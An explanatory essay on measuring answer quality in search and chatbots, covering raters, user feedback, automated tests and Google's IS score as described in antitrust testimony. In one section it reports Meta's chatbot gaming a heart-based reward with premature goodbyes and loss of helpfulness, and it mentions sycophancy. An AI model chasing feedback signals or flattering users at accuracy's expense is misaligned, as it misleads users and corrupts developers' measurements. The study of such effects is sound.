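# Search-style human rating for language-model systems: combining raters, user feedback and automated tests

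## Three ways to measure the quality of an answer

In search quality rating, companies pay people to score a search engine's results against written guidelines. These raters usually score results for questions that other people asked. According to *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020), Google had more than 10,000 raters by 2020, and each had to study a rulebook of more than 160 pages and take a test on it before starting work. Chatbot developers have adopted the practice. A chatbot uses a language model to compose an answer instead of listing web pages. A language model is a program that has learned to write from large amounts of existing text.

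Many requests to a search engine or language-model system have no single right answer, so raters can't simply mark each response right or wrong. In *Search evaluation at Google* (2008), Huffman, who led that work, gave the example that someone searching for "olympics" might want news, the medal table, the organisers' home page or the history of the games. Huffman added that almost any change to a ranking improves some searches and harms others. The quality of such a system is therefore an average over a huge number of requests, which its operators can only estimate from samples.

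Developers can measure the quality of an answer with paid ratings, user feedback and automated tests. Paid ratings are scores from people paid to judge answers. User feedback is either explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit in what users do, such as clicking a result or rephrasing a question. Automated tests are stored questions with checks that a computer applies to each answer.

### A question about ibuprofen

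Suppose a woman with back pain asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen would help. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen is a common painkiller for back pain and that she should keep to the dose on the packet. Many people could safely follow that advice, but she takes warfarin, a medicine that prevents blood clots, and did not think to mention it. People on warfarin should talk to a doctor before they start ibuprofen, according to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*. Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?* explains that warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen interferes with platelets and irritates the stomach lining, so together they can cause internal bleeding that is hard to stop. The chatbot's reply could therefore put her in hospital even though it contains no false statement about ibuprofen.

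More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

A rater who receives this exchange sees the question, the reply and the guidelines, but doesn't know about the warfarin. If the guidelines require raters to look for missing warnings, a careful rater will look up ibuprofen, find the list of medicines it interacts with and mark the reply down. A rater who checks only whether the statements are true will give it full marks. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and completeness by comparing answers that two chatbots gave in June 2024 about 20 cancer medicines with a German clinic's fact sheets. Median accuracy was 100% for both, but the median answer from Microsoft's Copilot covered only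 61% of the relevant information, and the median answer from Google's Gemini covered 74%. Answers to questions about precautions were the most accurate and the least complete. Those chatbots are long out of date, but whoever designs a rating task still has to decide how raters should treat omissions.

Raters also find it hard to agree on safety. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* (2025), raters scored an old model's answers on 87 medicines. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.25 for safety.

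Ratings take hours or days to arrive, and better raters cost more. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports on raters at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The best crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) were 19% more accurate than typical ones, but they cost five times as much and completed a fifteenth as much work.

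Unlike the rater, the woman knows about the warfarin. Her reaction arrives within seconds and costs the developer almost nothing to collect. But she does not know that the combination is a risk, so she may well press the thumbs-up for a quick, clear reply. Any bleeding would come later and would not appear in the chat log. Most likely, though, she will press nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages that Meta's chatbot sent.

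Her next message may be more informative than a button click. If she writes that she is on warfarin and asks whether that matters, she has shown what the reply left out, without meaning to grade it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the users' turns in 109 conversations. They found that users very often rephrased, corrected the model or asked for missing information, and that such feedback made up more than half of what users wrote later in long conversations. Praise was rare and did not always mean that the answer was good. In one of their two collections, many of the requests that ended in praise were attempts to talk the model into harmful answers, and users gave the praise as encouragement.

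An automated test pairs a saved question with a check on the reply. For the ibuprofen question, the check might be that the reply must advise anyone on a blood thinner to ask a doctor first. The simplest check searches the text for a word. For anything subtler, developers often prompt another language model, called a model judge, to grade the reply. OpenAI's health tests pair realistic conversations with scoring rubrics that physicians wrote. These tests can run on every new version, and they are cheap. Thomas and colleagues put the cost of a language model's labels at a twentieth of a typical crowd worker's. The ibuprofen reply should fail every time, but only if whoever wrote the check thought of blood thinners.

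Users can point out faults that automated graders overlook. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting a crucial detail. A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a model judge comparing the two picked it 55% of the time if a large model had written the revisions and 81% if a small one had. On real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%. These are less reliable because a model also decided which revision had fixed the fault, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24 on the same scale of agreement, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

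### Offline and live measurement

A team can use raters and automated tests to evaluate a new system before users have access to it. In this offline measurement, the team collects the system's answers to a fixed set of questions and scores them. Live measurement uses traffic from the running product.

The offline method predates search engines. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, traces it to experiments that Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran between 1958 and 1966. Librarians were then arguing about how to classify documents, mostly on philosophical grounds, and Cleverdon tested four schemes against each other. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, reports that indexers catalogued 18,000 papers under each scheme, and searchers then tested the catalogues with 1,200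 questions. Each question fitted one known paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. Critics objected that the questions were unrealistic and that the test ignored any irrelevant papers returned with the right one.

Cleverdon's second experiment answered much of this criticism. For about 200 research papers, he asked the authors to write down the question behind their work and to rate each of their references from 1 to 5 for its relevance to that question. Students checked all 1,400 documents against all 221 questions and asked the authors to judge any others that looked relevant. This produced a test collection, made up of documents, questions, and judgements of which documents suit which question. Anyone could run a new search method on it and compute a score without asking the authors again.

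A judgement about a document can be reused for as long as the document exists, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. When Sametinger and colleagues asked Gemini the same questions three times each, it sometimes answered a question once or twice and refused it the other times. A team can store the question and the standard for a good answer, but a person or a program must apply that standard to every new answer.

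By 2008 Google was combining the offline method with live experiments. Huffman described how trained evaluators scored single results or whole pages of them. In the live experiments, a small fraction of queries received the changed results while engineers watched what users clicked. For a change to the "related searches" feature, clicks could show whether people used the new suggestions, and evaluators could judge whether each suggestion was appropriate. The team also had to choose test queries carefully. A proposal to treat more words as synonyms looked good on an unweighted sample of the queries it affected. When the team weighted the sample by how much each change would matter to users, they found that the proposal went much too far. In Chinese it treated "small" and "big" as synonyms. In 2019, by Sullivan's count, Google ran more than 383,000 search quality tests, nearly 63,000 side-by-side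 comparisons and 17,000 live experiments, and made about 3,600 improvements.

A live experiment, or A/B test, assigns users at random to the old system or the new one, so that any difference in their behaviour comes either from the change or from chance. Ruling out chance takes a lot of traffic when feedback is rare. Han and colleagues tested versions of Meta's chatbot on a million prompts each. At a rate of 0.1%, the old version would get about 1,000 hearts. One new version got roughly 97 more, a rise of 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. An A/B test of two replies about ibuprofen would also give some real patients the worse one, which is a good reason to decide between them offline first.

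Automated checks can run on live traffic too. OpenAI uses them to flag possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health answers, and reported in June 2026 that the share of answers flagged had fallen by 71% in two months. This compares two periods rather than two randomized groups, so a change in what people asked may explain part of the fall.

### Gold labels, scores and comparisons

Raters and automated graders both make mistakes. To find them, a team needs gold labels, which are judgements it treats as correct. Thomas and colleagues argue that the best source of these labels is the person who needed the information, as at Cranfield, where the authors judged documents for their own questions. Bing's gold collection came largely from people rating the results of their own searches, and held about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. When raters and a model disagree, a team can use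 such a collection to find out which of them is wrong.

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not the error that raters share. The average of *n* independent ratings equals the true quality, plus the shared error, plus a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If raters don't realize that people who type a company's name mostly want its website, a thousand more labels from the same raters will repeat the mistake.

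The gold label for the ibuprofen question has to come from two people. The woman is the best judge of whether the reply dealt with her problem and whether she could follow it, but she is a poor judge of whether it was safe, so a doctor or pharmacist must judge that carefully. Search has a milder form of this problem, as Thomas and colleagues concede that unreliable results can sway even people who are judging their own searches.

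Raters can make absolute or comparative judgements. In an absolute judgement, they place one answer on a scale, such as Google's Needs Met and Page Quality scales. In a comparative judgement, they only pick the better of two answers. People find this easier, and it doesn't matter if one rater is stricter than another. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If two replies both leave out the warning about warfarin, a rater will choose the clearer one, and the result won't record the omission. OpenAI had physicians make both kinds of judgement. A panel rated the model's answers higher than answers written by other physicians, but it also looked for specific failures such as a missed warning sign.

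### Measuring with a signal and training on it

Developers can also use comparisons to train the chatbot itself. A developer collects many pairs of answers, records which answer people preferred in each pair, and uses this data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. Under the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. A score used this way is called a reward signal. It need not come from paid annotators. For example, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether an answer would receive a heart.

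According to Sullivan, Google uses ratings in aggregate to judge whether its ranking systems work, and a rating does not directly change where the page ranks. Bing, by contrast, retrained parts of its ranking system on labels from a language model, and relevance improved in one step by as much as it usually would in about six months. Thomas and colleagues nonetheless warn that a system trained this way may learn the quirks of its labeller instead of what searchers want.

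Meta had a similar problem with hearts. The heart model worked well as a measure before Meta trained the chatbot on it. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been directly optimised for hearts, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. When Meta trained on the score at the heaviest weighting, hearts rose by 28% in a live experiment, but the score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16%. The share of chatbot messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these messages came before the conversation was over. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so part of the rise in hearts may have come from the extra goodbyes.

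The same chatbot ended only about half as many of its messages with a question. Many of the lost questions were probably offers of further help, but the woman on warfarin needed a closing question about other medicines. The heart model would not have made up for the loss, because it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and mostly gave higher scores for a warm tone. Pleasing users at the expense of accuracy is known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of it. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score for release decisions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

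## How Google turns raters' judgements into a quality score

Much of how Google's rating programme works is public. The company publishes the guidelines its raters follow, and in October 2023 Pandu Nayak, then its vice president of search, explained much of the rest under oath in the US government's antitrust case against Google (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023).

### Hiring and instructing raters

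Google hires its raters through outside vendors. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 16,000 raters in late 2023, with 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America.

Raters study Google's guidelines for their qualifying test. Nayak called these guidelines a product specification for search, because they describe the results that Google is trying to produce. Copies leaked as early as 2008, but Google did not publish the full text until November 2015. It now issues a new version at least once a year. The latest edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), came out on 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. It was still current in October 2026, according to Rijo. Its additions include examples for rating AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its results. If a new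 edition changes the standard, Google can't simply compare new scores with old ones, because part of any difference may come from the changed instructions.

Google tells raters to represent the people of their locale, meaning the language and place they rate for. They must set aside their personal opinions, religious beliefs and politics, and tell their employer if they don't know the locale well enough. They must also turn off ad blockers so that they see each page as an ordinary visitor would.

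The same query can mean different things depending on the user's device and location. A 2014 Google newsletter, which government lawyers asked Nayak about in court, discussed the query "norton pub". Desktop users meant the publisher Norton, while phone users wanted a pub. Two of the three results that phone users clicked most were about a pub in Rochester, New York, and were of little use to people elsewhere.

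### Intent and the two rating scales

Raters first have to work out what the person wanted. Google distinguishes between people who want to know something (with simple facts as a special case), do something, reach a particular website or visit a place in person. Many queries have more than one intent. Nayak gave the example of "Bank of America". People who search for it on a desktop computer usually want the bank's home page, but on a phone they often want the nearest cash machine.

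The Needs Met scale measures how well a result serves that intent. Its levels are Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. Some queries are too broad or ambiguous for any single result to be rated Fully Meets. Nayak showed the court an example of a result that was on topic but still fell short. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a sound page about filling prescriptions. The person wanted to know whether a friend or relative could collect the medicine, and a later version of the ranking returned a government page that answered this.

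The Page Quality scale runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps in between. The rater gets a web address without a query and judges how well the page achieves its purpose. If that purpose is harmful or deceptive, the rater gives the page the Lowest rating. Otherwise, the rater examines the main content, looks up the reputation of the site and its authors, and considers their experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google tells raters to believe reputable independent sources over a site's description of itself. The type of page doesn't matter, so a joke page can score as high as an encyclopedia article.

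The same result can get a high rating on one scale and a low rating on the other. For example, an excellent page about the wrong Norton deserves a high Page Quality rating and a low Needs Met rating.

Google sets a stricter Page Quality standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where a bad page could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, or the welfare of society, including elections and trust in public institutions. The guidelines treat this as a spectrum: tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong to the category, a weather forecast may, and a list of music award winners almost certainly does not. To place a topic, raters can ask whether a careful person would go to an expert to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. By that test, when to go to the emergency room clearly qualifies, and how often to replace a toothbrush is borderline. A question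 about taking ibuprofen with warfarin would also clearly qualify.

### From one rating to the IS score

Google combines these judgements into its information satisfaction (IS) score, which runs from 0 to 100. As Nayak described the process, Google draws a representative sample of search queries, and raters judge the results for each one. Google then combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, and the query scores into a score for the whole set. The score reflects whether results are relevant and whether they come from reliable sources.

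According to *Using CI Techniques For Experimentation At Scale*, by Jagnik, a Google engineer, an evaluation may use anything from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands of queries, which Google takes from filtered and anonymised search logs or generates artificially. Running 50,000 queries through both an old and a new system produces a million results to score.

A good result at the top of the page helps more people than the same result further down, so Google gives higher positions more weight. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023), a set of slides by an expert witness who challenged Google's expert at the trial, gives the weights for one version of the score, IS4@5. This version covers the first five items on the page, including special features as well as ordinary links. The weights are 1.00, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, or roughly one divided by the position.

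The following calculation is illustrative. It uses those weights, but the ratings are invented, and so are the points for each Needs Met level (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100). It also leaves out Page Quality. Suppose the query is "ibuprofen with warfarin" and raters judge the first five results like this:

| Position | Rating | Points | Weight | Points × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly Meets | 75 | 1.00 | 75.00 |
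| 2 | Moderately Meets | 50 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| 3 | Highly Meets | 75 | 0.33 | 24.75 |
| 4 | Slightly Meets | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 | Fails to Meet | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 2.28 | 131.00 |

Dividing 131 by the total weight of 2.28 gives a query score of 57.5. A plain average of the five ratings would be 45, because it would give the worst results, which are at the bottom, the same weight as the others. If a new ranking swaps the second and third results, the score rises to 59.3. If it swaps the fourth and fifth instead, the score falls by about half a point.

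Nayak used a set of 15,000 queries as his example in court. If the overall score were a simple average over those queries, the better ordering of this one query would raise it by about 0.0001. A change would have to improve about 4,000 queries by the same amount as this one to raise the overall score by half a point.

### What one point means

Nayak estimated that Google would lose half a point of IS if it removed Wikipedia from its index. He offered the comparison because a point of IS is hard to define directly. He also guessed that Google had led Bing by three or four points at various times, which is six to eight times the estimated loss from removing Wikipedia.

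Google's staff had long believed, in Nayak's words "almost as an article of faith", that a higher IS score meant a more helpful search engine. Its data scientists tested this by checking whether changes in IS went along with changes in how much people used search. They found a roughly linear relationship over the range tested, though the public version of the testimony omits the size of the effect. They also warned that the relationship might not be linear outside that range, so a much worse search engine could lose far more traffic than the study implied. How much people search is only a rough sign of how well the engine serves them, since someone who gets a poor answer may have to search again.

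An average can also hide serious failures. If a change cut the score for one query in every 10,000 from 100 to 0, the overall score would fall by just 0.01 points, even if those queries were all about dangerous combinations of medicines. Removing Wikipedia would lower it 50 times as much. Google's search team partly guards against this by setting yearly goals for Page Quality as well as for IS. In 2021 it also had a separate IS goal for emerging markets such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, where the worldwide figure might otherwise hide a decline.

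### Testing a change with old ratings

Google's engineers can often get an IS score for a new idea without waiting for raters. Nayak explained how under cross-examination (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Raters have already judged the results that the current system returns for the query set. An engineer runs the same queries through the changed system, which usually returns many of the same pages. Google reuses the ratings for those pages and sends raters only the pages that haven't been rated. If the change only reorders the results, it needs no new ratings.

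The tests therefore take few resources, and engineers need little or no approval to run them. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, in 2023 the company ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes. Tests and side-by-side comparisons had both nearly doubled from the 2019 figures that Sullivan gave, launches had grown by about a third, and live experiments had stayed level. Most of the 719,326 tests relied largely on ratings Google already had, so it did not assemble raters that many times.

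Ratings can become inaccurate over time. A "best laptop" page that a rater liked last year may be out of date now, even if nobody has edited it. A team that reuses ratings needs a rule for when they expire, and for fast-changing subjects they may have to expire within days.

### Side-by-side comparisons and chance

For a side-by-side comparison, Google shows raters the results with and without a proposed change and asks which set they prefer and why. Raters have to judge every pair afresh, which Nayak gave as the reason Google runs fewer of these comparisons than of the cheaper tests. But raters see the results together, so they can take into account duplicates and missing points of view, which rating each result alone can miss.

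Suppose, as an illustration, that raters make 200 comparisons. They prefer the new system in 90, prefer the old one in 70 and call the other 40 a tie. The new system is ahead, but it might have got there by luck. A sign test, which counts only which side won each comparison, can estimate how likely that is. It drops the ties and treats the remaining 160 comparisons as coin tosses. If the two systems were equally good, the difference between their wins would typically be around √160, or 12.6. The actual difference is 20, so

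z = (90 − 70) / √(90 + 70) = 20 / 12.6 ≈ 1.6

By convention, a team treats a difference as real only if z is at least 1.96. If the two systems were equally good, a gap of 20 or more in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The new system won 56% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 64%, so the result doesn't establish which system is better.

The team could collect more comparisons. If the new system's true advantage is as large as it looks here, they would need a little over 600 in total to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They should choose the number in advance, because if they keep adding comparisons and stop as soon as z passes 1.96, they will too often declare a winner when neither system is better. The comparisons also have to be independent. If the 200 came from four raters judging the same 50 queries, they would contain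 less information than comparisons on 200 different queries, because one odd query could affect four votes.

The test ignores ties, but they reduce the new system's margin. With 90 wins, 70 losses and 40 ties, raters prefer the new system by 10 percentage points. With the same wins and losses and 4,000 ties, z would still be 1.6, but the margin would be about half a point, and the team might reasonably decide the change wasn't worth the trouble.

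An organisation that runs many comparisons will get many misleading results by chance. If Google had applied the 1.96 threshold once to each of its 124,942 comparisons in 2023, and none of the changes had made any difference, about 6,200 would still have passed, half of them in favour of the new system. That is a good reason to ask for a second kind of evidence before a launch.

### From a promising test to a launch

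Some of that evidence comes from live experiments. Google usually starts by giving a change to 0.1% of users and comparing them with a control group. It looks at what people click, how many searches they make, how often they give up and how long they take to click on a result. Experienced engineers and data scientists then review all the results with legal and privacy specialists and decide whether to launch the change. They also weigh its effect on speed, computing capacity and system complexity.

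These measurements can conflict. Nayak testified that when Google improves page quality, live experiments tend to come out slightly worse. Some low-quality pages have headlines that people can't resist, so demoting them reduces clicks. A team that judged changes by clicks alone would move those pages back up. Google therefore uses live experiments as one piece of evidence and keeps IS as its main measure.

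In 2017, for example, Google tested a change to Navboost, a system that records which results people clicked for past queries. Navboost then held 18 months of clicks, and Google wanted to cut this to 13 months so that the system could process the data faster. Its engineers ran an evaluation on random traffic, a side-by-side comparison and a live experiment. In the live experiment, they mixed results from the two versions into one list and used people's clicks to judge which version's results were better. They found no meaningful difference in quality, and Google launched the change.

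Google states on its website that it doesn't launch a change unless it can show that the change makes things better for people. The Navboost change made search cheaper to run without making the results measurably better. To decide on a change like this, the team has to ask whether the new system is noticeably worse rather than whether it is better. In the illustrative comparison above, the interval from 49% to 64% doesn't establish that the new system is better, but it makes a serious loss of quality unlikely. A much smaller test might also find no significant difference, simply because it was too small to detect one.

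### How ratings influence rankings

Google repeats in the guidelines that no single rating directly changes a page's position, and adds that people could never rate every page on the web. But evidence at the trial established that Google trains its ranking systems partly on ratings.

Nayak confirmed that Google trains two of its main ranking systems, RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT, partly on IS ratings. RankBrain adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results for a query. Google first trains it on records of what people searched for and clicked, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on IS ratings. RankEmbed BERT places queries and pages in a mathematical space where a page lies close to the queries it answers, which helps Google find good pages for unusual queries. Google trains it in the same two stages. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a September 2025 court ruling lists its training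 data as 70 days of search logs plus raters' scores. Oard's slides quote Google's expert as listing DeepRank, which uses a language model to judge relevance, among the systems fine-tuned on ratings. The same list includes even Navboost, which has settings that Google chose to maximise IS.

Ratings also help engineers set simpler ranking signals. According to notes in *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another court exhibit, engineers fit a curve to most signals by regression, using data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. For example, if a signal counts how many of the query's words appear in a page's title, an engineer might choose an S-shaped curve to turn this count into a score, and find the midpoint that best separates the results raters liked from those they didn't. Google can then apply the curve to billions of pages that no rater has seen.

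When a rater gives a page a low score, Google doesn't look up that score the next time someone searches. It uses the rating, along with many others, to determine the settings of a formula. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* describes an internal Google presentation that puts the total at about a million ratings. Changing one rating would hardly affect the formula, and any effect would apply to all similar pages, including the rated one. The formula could shift considerably if many ratings changed in the same direction. In January 2025, Google told raters that they could give the Lowest rating to pages with automatically produced content that adds little value. If thousands of raters did so and Google trained on their ratings, such pages could rank lower across the web. Google hints at this in its rater guidelines when it explains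 that ratings also improve search by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

The guidelines describe the results Google wants, and Google uses a separate set of formulas to try to find them. This distinction explains two statements that website owners might find confusing. In February 2026, Google told the UK's competition authority that it designs its algorithms to return results that are relevant and of high quality as the guidelines describe them (Google, 2026). In May, Google's John Mueller said that the guidelines are not a guide to search ranking, as Search Engine Roundtable reported.

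Google also needs clicks because a million ratings cover only a tiny part of what people search for. The internal presentation compares them with about 100 billion clicks. In one of its examples, people search for a vet by name, starting with "dr". Pages with the veterinary abbreviation "dvm" in the title deserved a higher rank for such queries. The 15,000-query set contained only a couple of relevant examples, while the click records contained about a million. Nayak testified that Google could not train RankBrain on ratings alone. Ratings, in turn, can correct the preference for enticing headlines that a system would learn from clicks.

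### The dispute over Google's lead on Bing

Training on ratings makes it harder to use the same kind of rating to compare Google with a competitor. Oard argued that Google was "teaching to the test" because it tuned its rankings to please its own raters and Bing did not tune for them. Google would score well with those raters even if users found the two search engines equally good, much as Meta's chatbot earned extra hearts by saying goodbye. Testing on queries kept out of the training data would not remove this advantage, because the raters would still be following the same guidelines.

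In a June 2022 report, Edward Fox, the computer scientist who appeared as Google's expert, put Google 3.924 points ahead of Bing on IS4@5, give or take 0.328. Oard objected that Google had its raters judge every query as it would appear on a phone, so a search engine that had put more effort into its desktop version would get no credit for it. He cited an August 2020 Google document with the line "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing". When a lawyer asked Fox what the gap would be on desktop, he could only reply that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile.

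Google also had difficulty showing Bing's results to raters fairly. In July 2020, its staff compared two methods to find out why their results were so different. When they copied whole pages of results from Bing, Bing didn't have the user's location, so Google looked much better on local searches. When they showed raters live pages instead, both engines had the location, but Bing's side included maps and listings while Google's had only plain links, which favoured Bing. A team that used only one of these methods would have mistaken a fault in the set-up for a difference in quality.

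Judging pages on phones makes sense for a company that mainly wants to track its own mobile search, but it is a poor basis for a general claim about which search engine is better. Google could have answered this objection by having raters judge the same queries in both formats and weighting the scores by how often people use each device. The desktop document does not settle the matter either, because its public version omits the underlying figures and it predates Fox's report by almost two years.

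The size of the gap with Bing mattered in court because the government argued that Google's lead came from far more user data. Fox had compared Google's normal system with one in which the company had retrained six components on less of that data. The scores differed by only 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could have been zero. The difference was about 3% of the measured gap with Bing, and would still be only about 6% if the real gap were half as large. Correcting the Bing comparison was therefore not enough for Oard's case, so he also argued that Fox's experiment had missed most of the benefit of user data. Google had not retrained the components that handle spelling, indexing or whole-page layout, and the experiment could not measure how engineers use such data to find problems and think of improvements.

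## Writing a rating task for generated answers

Much of Google's method also works for a chatbot. Raters still have to work out what the person wanted, represent the people of their locale and follow a written standard. But a chatbot's answers are new each time, so its developers can't reuse old ratings as Google does and need fresh ones for almost every trial of a new version. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate answers from four search engines that write their own replies, and each answer took about four minutes. At that rate, rating one version of a chatbot on 15,000 requests, the size of the query set Nayak described in court, would take about 1,000 hours.

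A team can save raters some of that time by storing each request with an agreed description of what the person wanted and a list of points a good answer must cover.

### Google's scales and AI Overviews

Google's guidelines already had a rule for results that people can use without clicking, such as a weather forecast or a calculator. Google calls these special content result blocks, and an AI Overview fits that description. If most people wouldn't click a link in the block, raters judge its content alone. If some or many people would, raters may also consider the linked pages, and the block and the pages must both be helpful to earn a high Needs Met rating. In some tasks, raters score only the block or only the linked pages. Separate scores can show whether a poor overview linked to good pages.

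Page Quality is harder to adapt. Raters can look up the reputation of a website and its authors, but a generated answer has no author with a record to examine. Google tells raters to rate the Page Quality of the linked page, so the score doesn't measure the summary.

Raters may use Fully Meets, the top rating on the Needs Met scale, only when nearly everyone wants the same specific thing, such as the population of New York City in 2012, and they must check the fact first. For most requests that call for a written explanation, the highest possible rating is therefore Highly Meets. That rating still requires accuracy and, on medical and scientific questions, agreement with the established consensus, unless the person clearly wants an alternative view.

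The September 2025 guidelines added three AI Overview examples, one of Slightly Meets and two of Fails to Meet, according to Haynes (2025), a search consultant. None shows raters what a good overview looks like. A team writing its own guidelines should also include good answers and especially borderline ones, such as an accurate answer that lacks a warning.

Google tells raters not to mark down a special block for being out of date, because hours or days may pass between the search and the rating. This rule is reasonable for share prices, but if a chatbot names someone who left office last year as the current officeholder, raters following it would overlook a real mistake. The team should record when the chatbot gave each answer and ask raters whether it was correct then.

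### Choosing the requests

Real requests show what people ask and how they phrase it, but raters have to read them. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate possible replies. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew people were reading them, and some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

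The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI also runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which is designed to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little, especially from short texts. Contractors are told to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they will already have read it by then.

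Some tasks also include a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they live. This worsens the privacy problem but can improve the ratings. If the woman with back pain had mentioned her warfarin to ChatGPT a month earlier, only a rater who knew about it could tell that the reply should have taken it into account. A team could reduce this conflict by giving raters only the facts relevant to the request, such as the warfarin but not the name of her town.

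Invented requests avoid the privacy problem, and a team can write as many as it likes about rare dangers, but they cover only what their writers think of. They are particularly useful for controlled comparisons. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" differently. A team can easily write such pairs but might have to search real traffic for a long time to find one.

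Public questions are a third source, though a system may find the original answers online and copy them. Liu and colleagues tested this with questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They submitted some new questions to the search engines within five minutes of each post, before the engines could have found it, and compared the results with those for questions from before July 2018. About 18% of answers to the old questions cited the forum, compared with less than 1% for the new ones. But the share of sentences fully supported by their sources was almost the same, at 48.5% for old questions and 46.1% for new ones.

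The type of question mattered much more. The engines fully supported 44% of their sentences on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, but 66% on Google queries answerable with a few words from a Wikipedia paragraph. A team can raise or lower its score just by changing the mix of requests.

A team that oversamples some types of request can correct the overall average by weighting each type by its share of real traffic. Suppose health questions make up 5% of traffic, but the team makes them 25% of its sample because mistakes about health are serious. If health answers score 60 on average and the rest score 80, the plain average of the sample is 75, and the weighted average is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 79. The team should also report the 60, since health answers barely affect the weighted average.

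A chatbot may also answer the same request well once and badly the next time, so the team has to decide how many answers to collect for each request. With *n* requests and *k* answers to each, the variance of the average score is

*V*ᵣ/*n* + *V*ₐ/(*nk*)

where *V*ᵣ is the variance between requests and *V*ₐ is the variance between repeated answers to one request, including rating error. If the team can afford *N* = *nk* ratings, this equals (*kV*ᵣ + *V*ₐ)/*N*, which is smallest when *k* is 1. One answer to each of 1,000 requests therefore gives a more precise average than five answers to each of 200. For a dangerous request, though, the team needs repeated answers, because it wants to know whether the chatbot ever gets it wrong.

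### Rating claims, whole answers or conversations

One way to deal with an answer that mixes true and false statements is to split it into claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims, each of which had to state one fact and make sense by itself. The model then compared each claim with the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

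| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page had 2023) |
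| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the mission only loops around it) |
| Omitted | No page covers it | 7.0% | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as failures, which comes to 11.0% of claims. Counting Vague as well would have raised the figure to 15.4%. A team should decide which labels count as failures before it sees the results.

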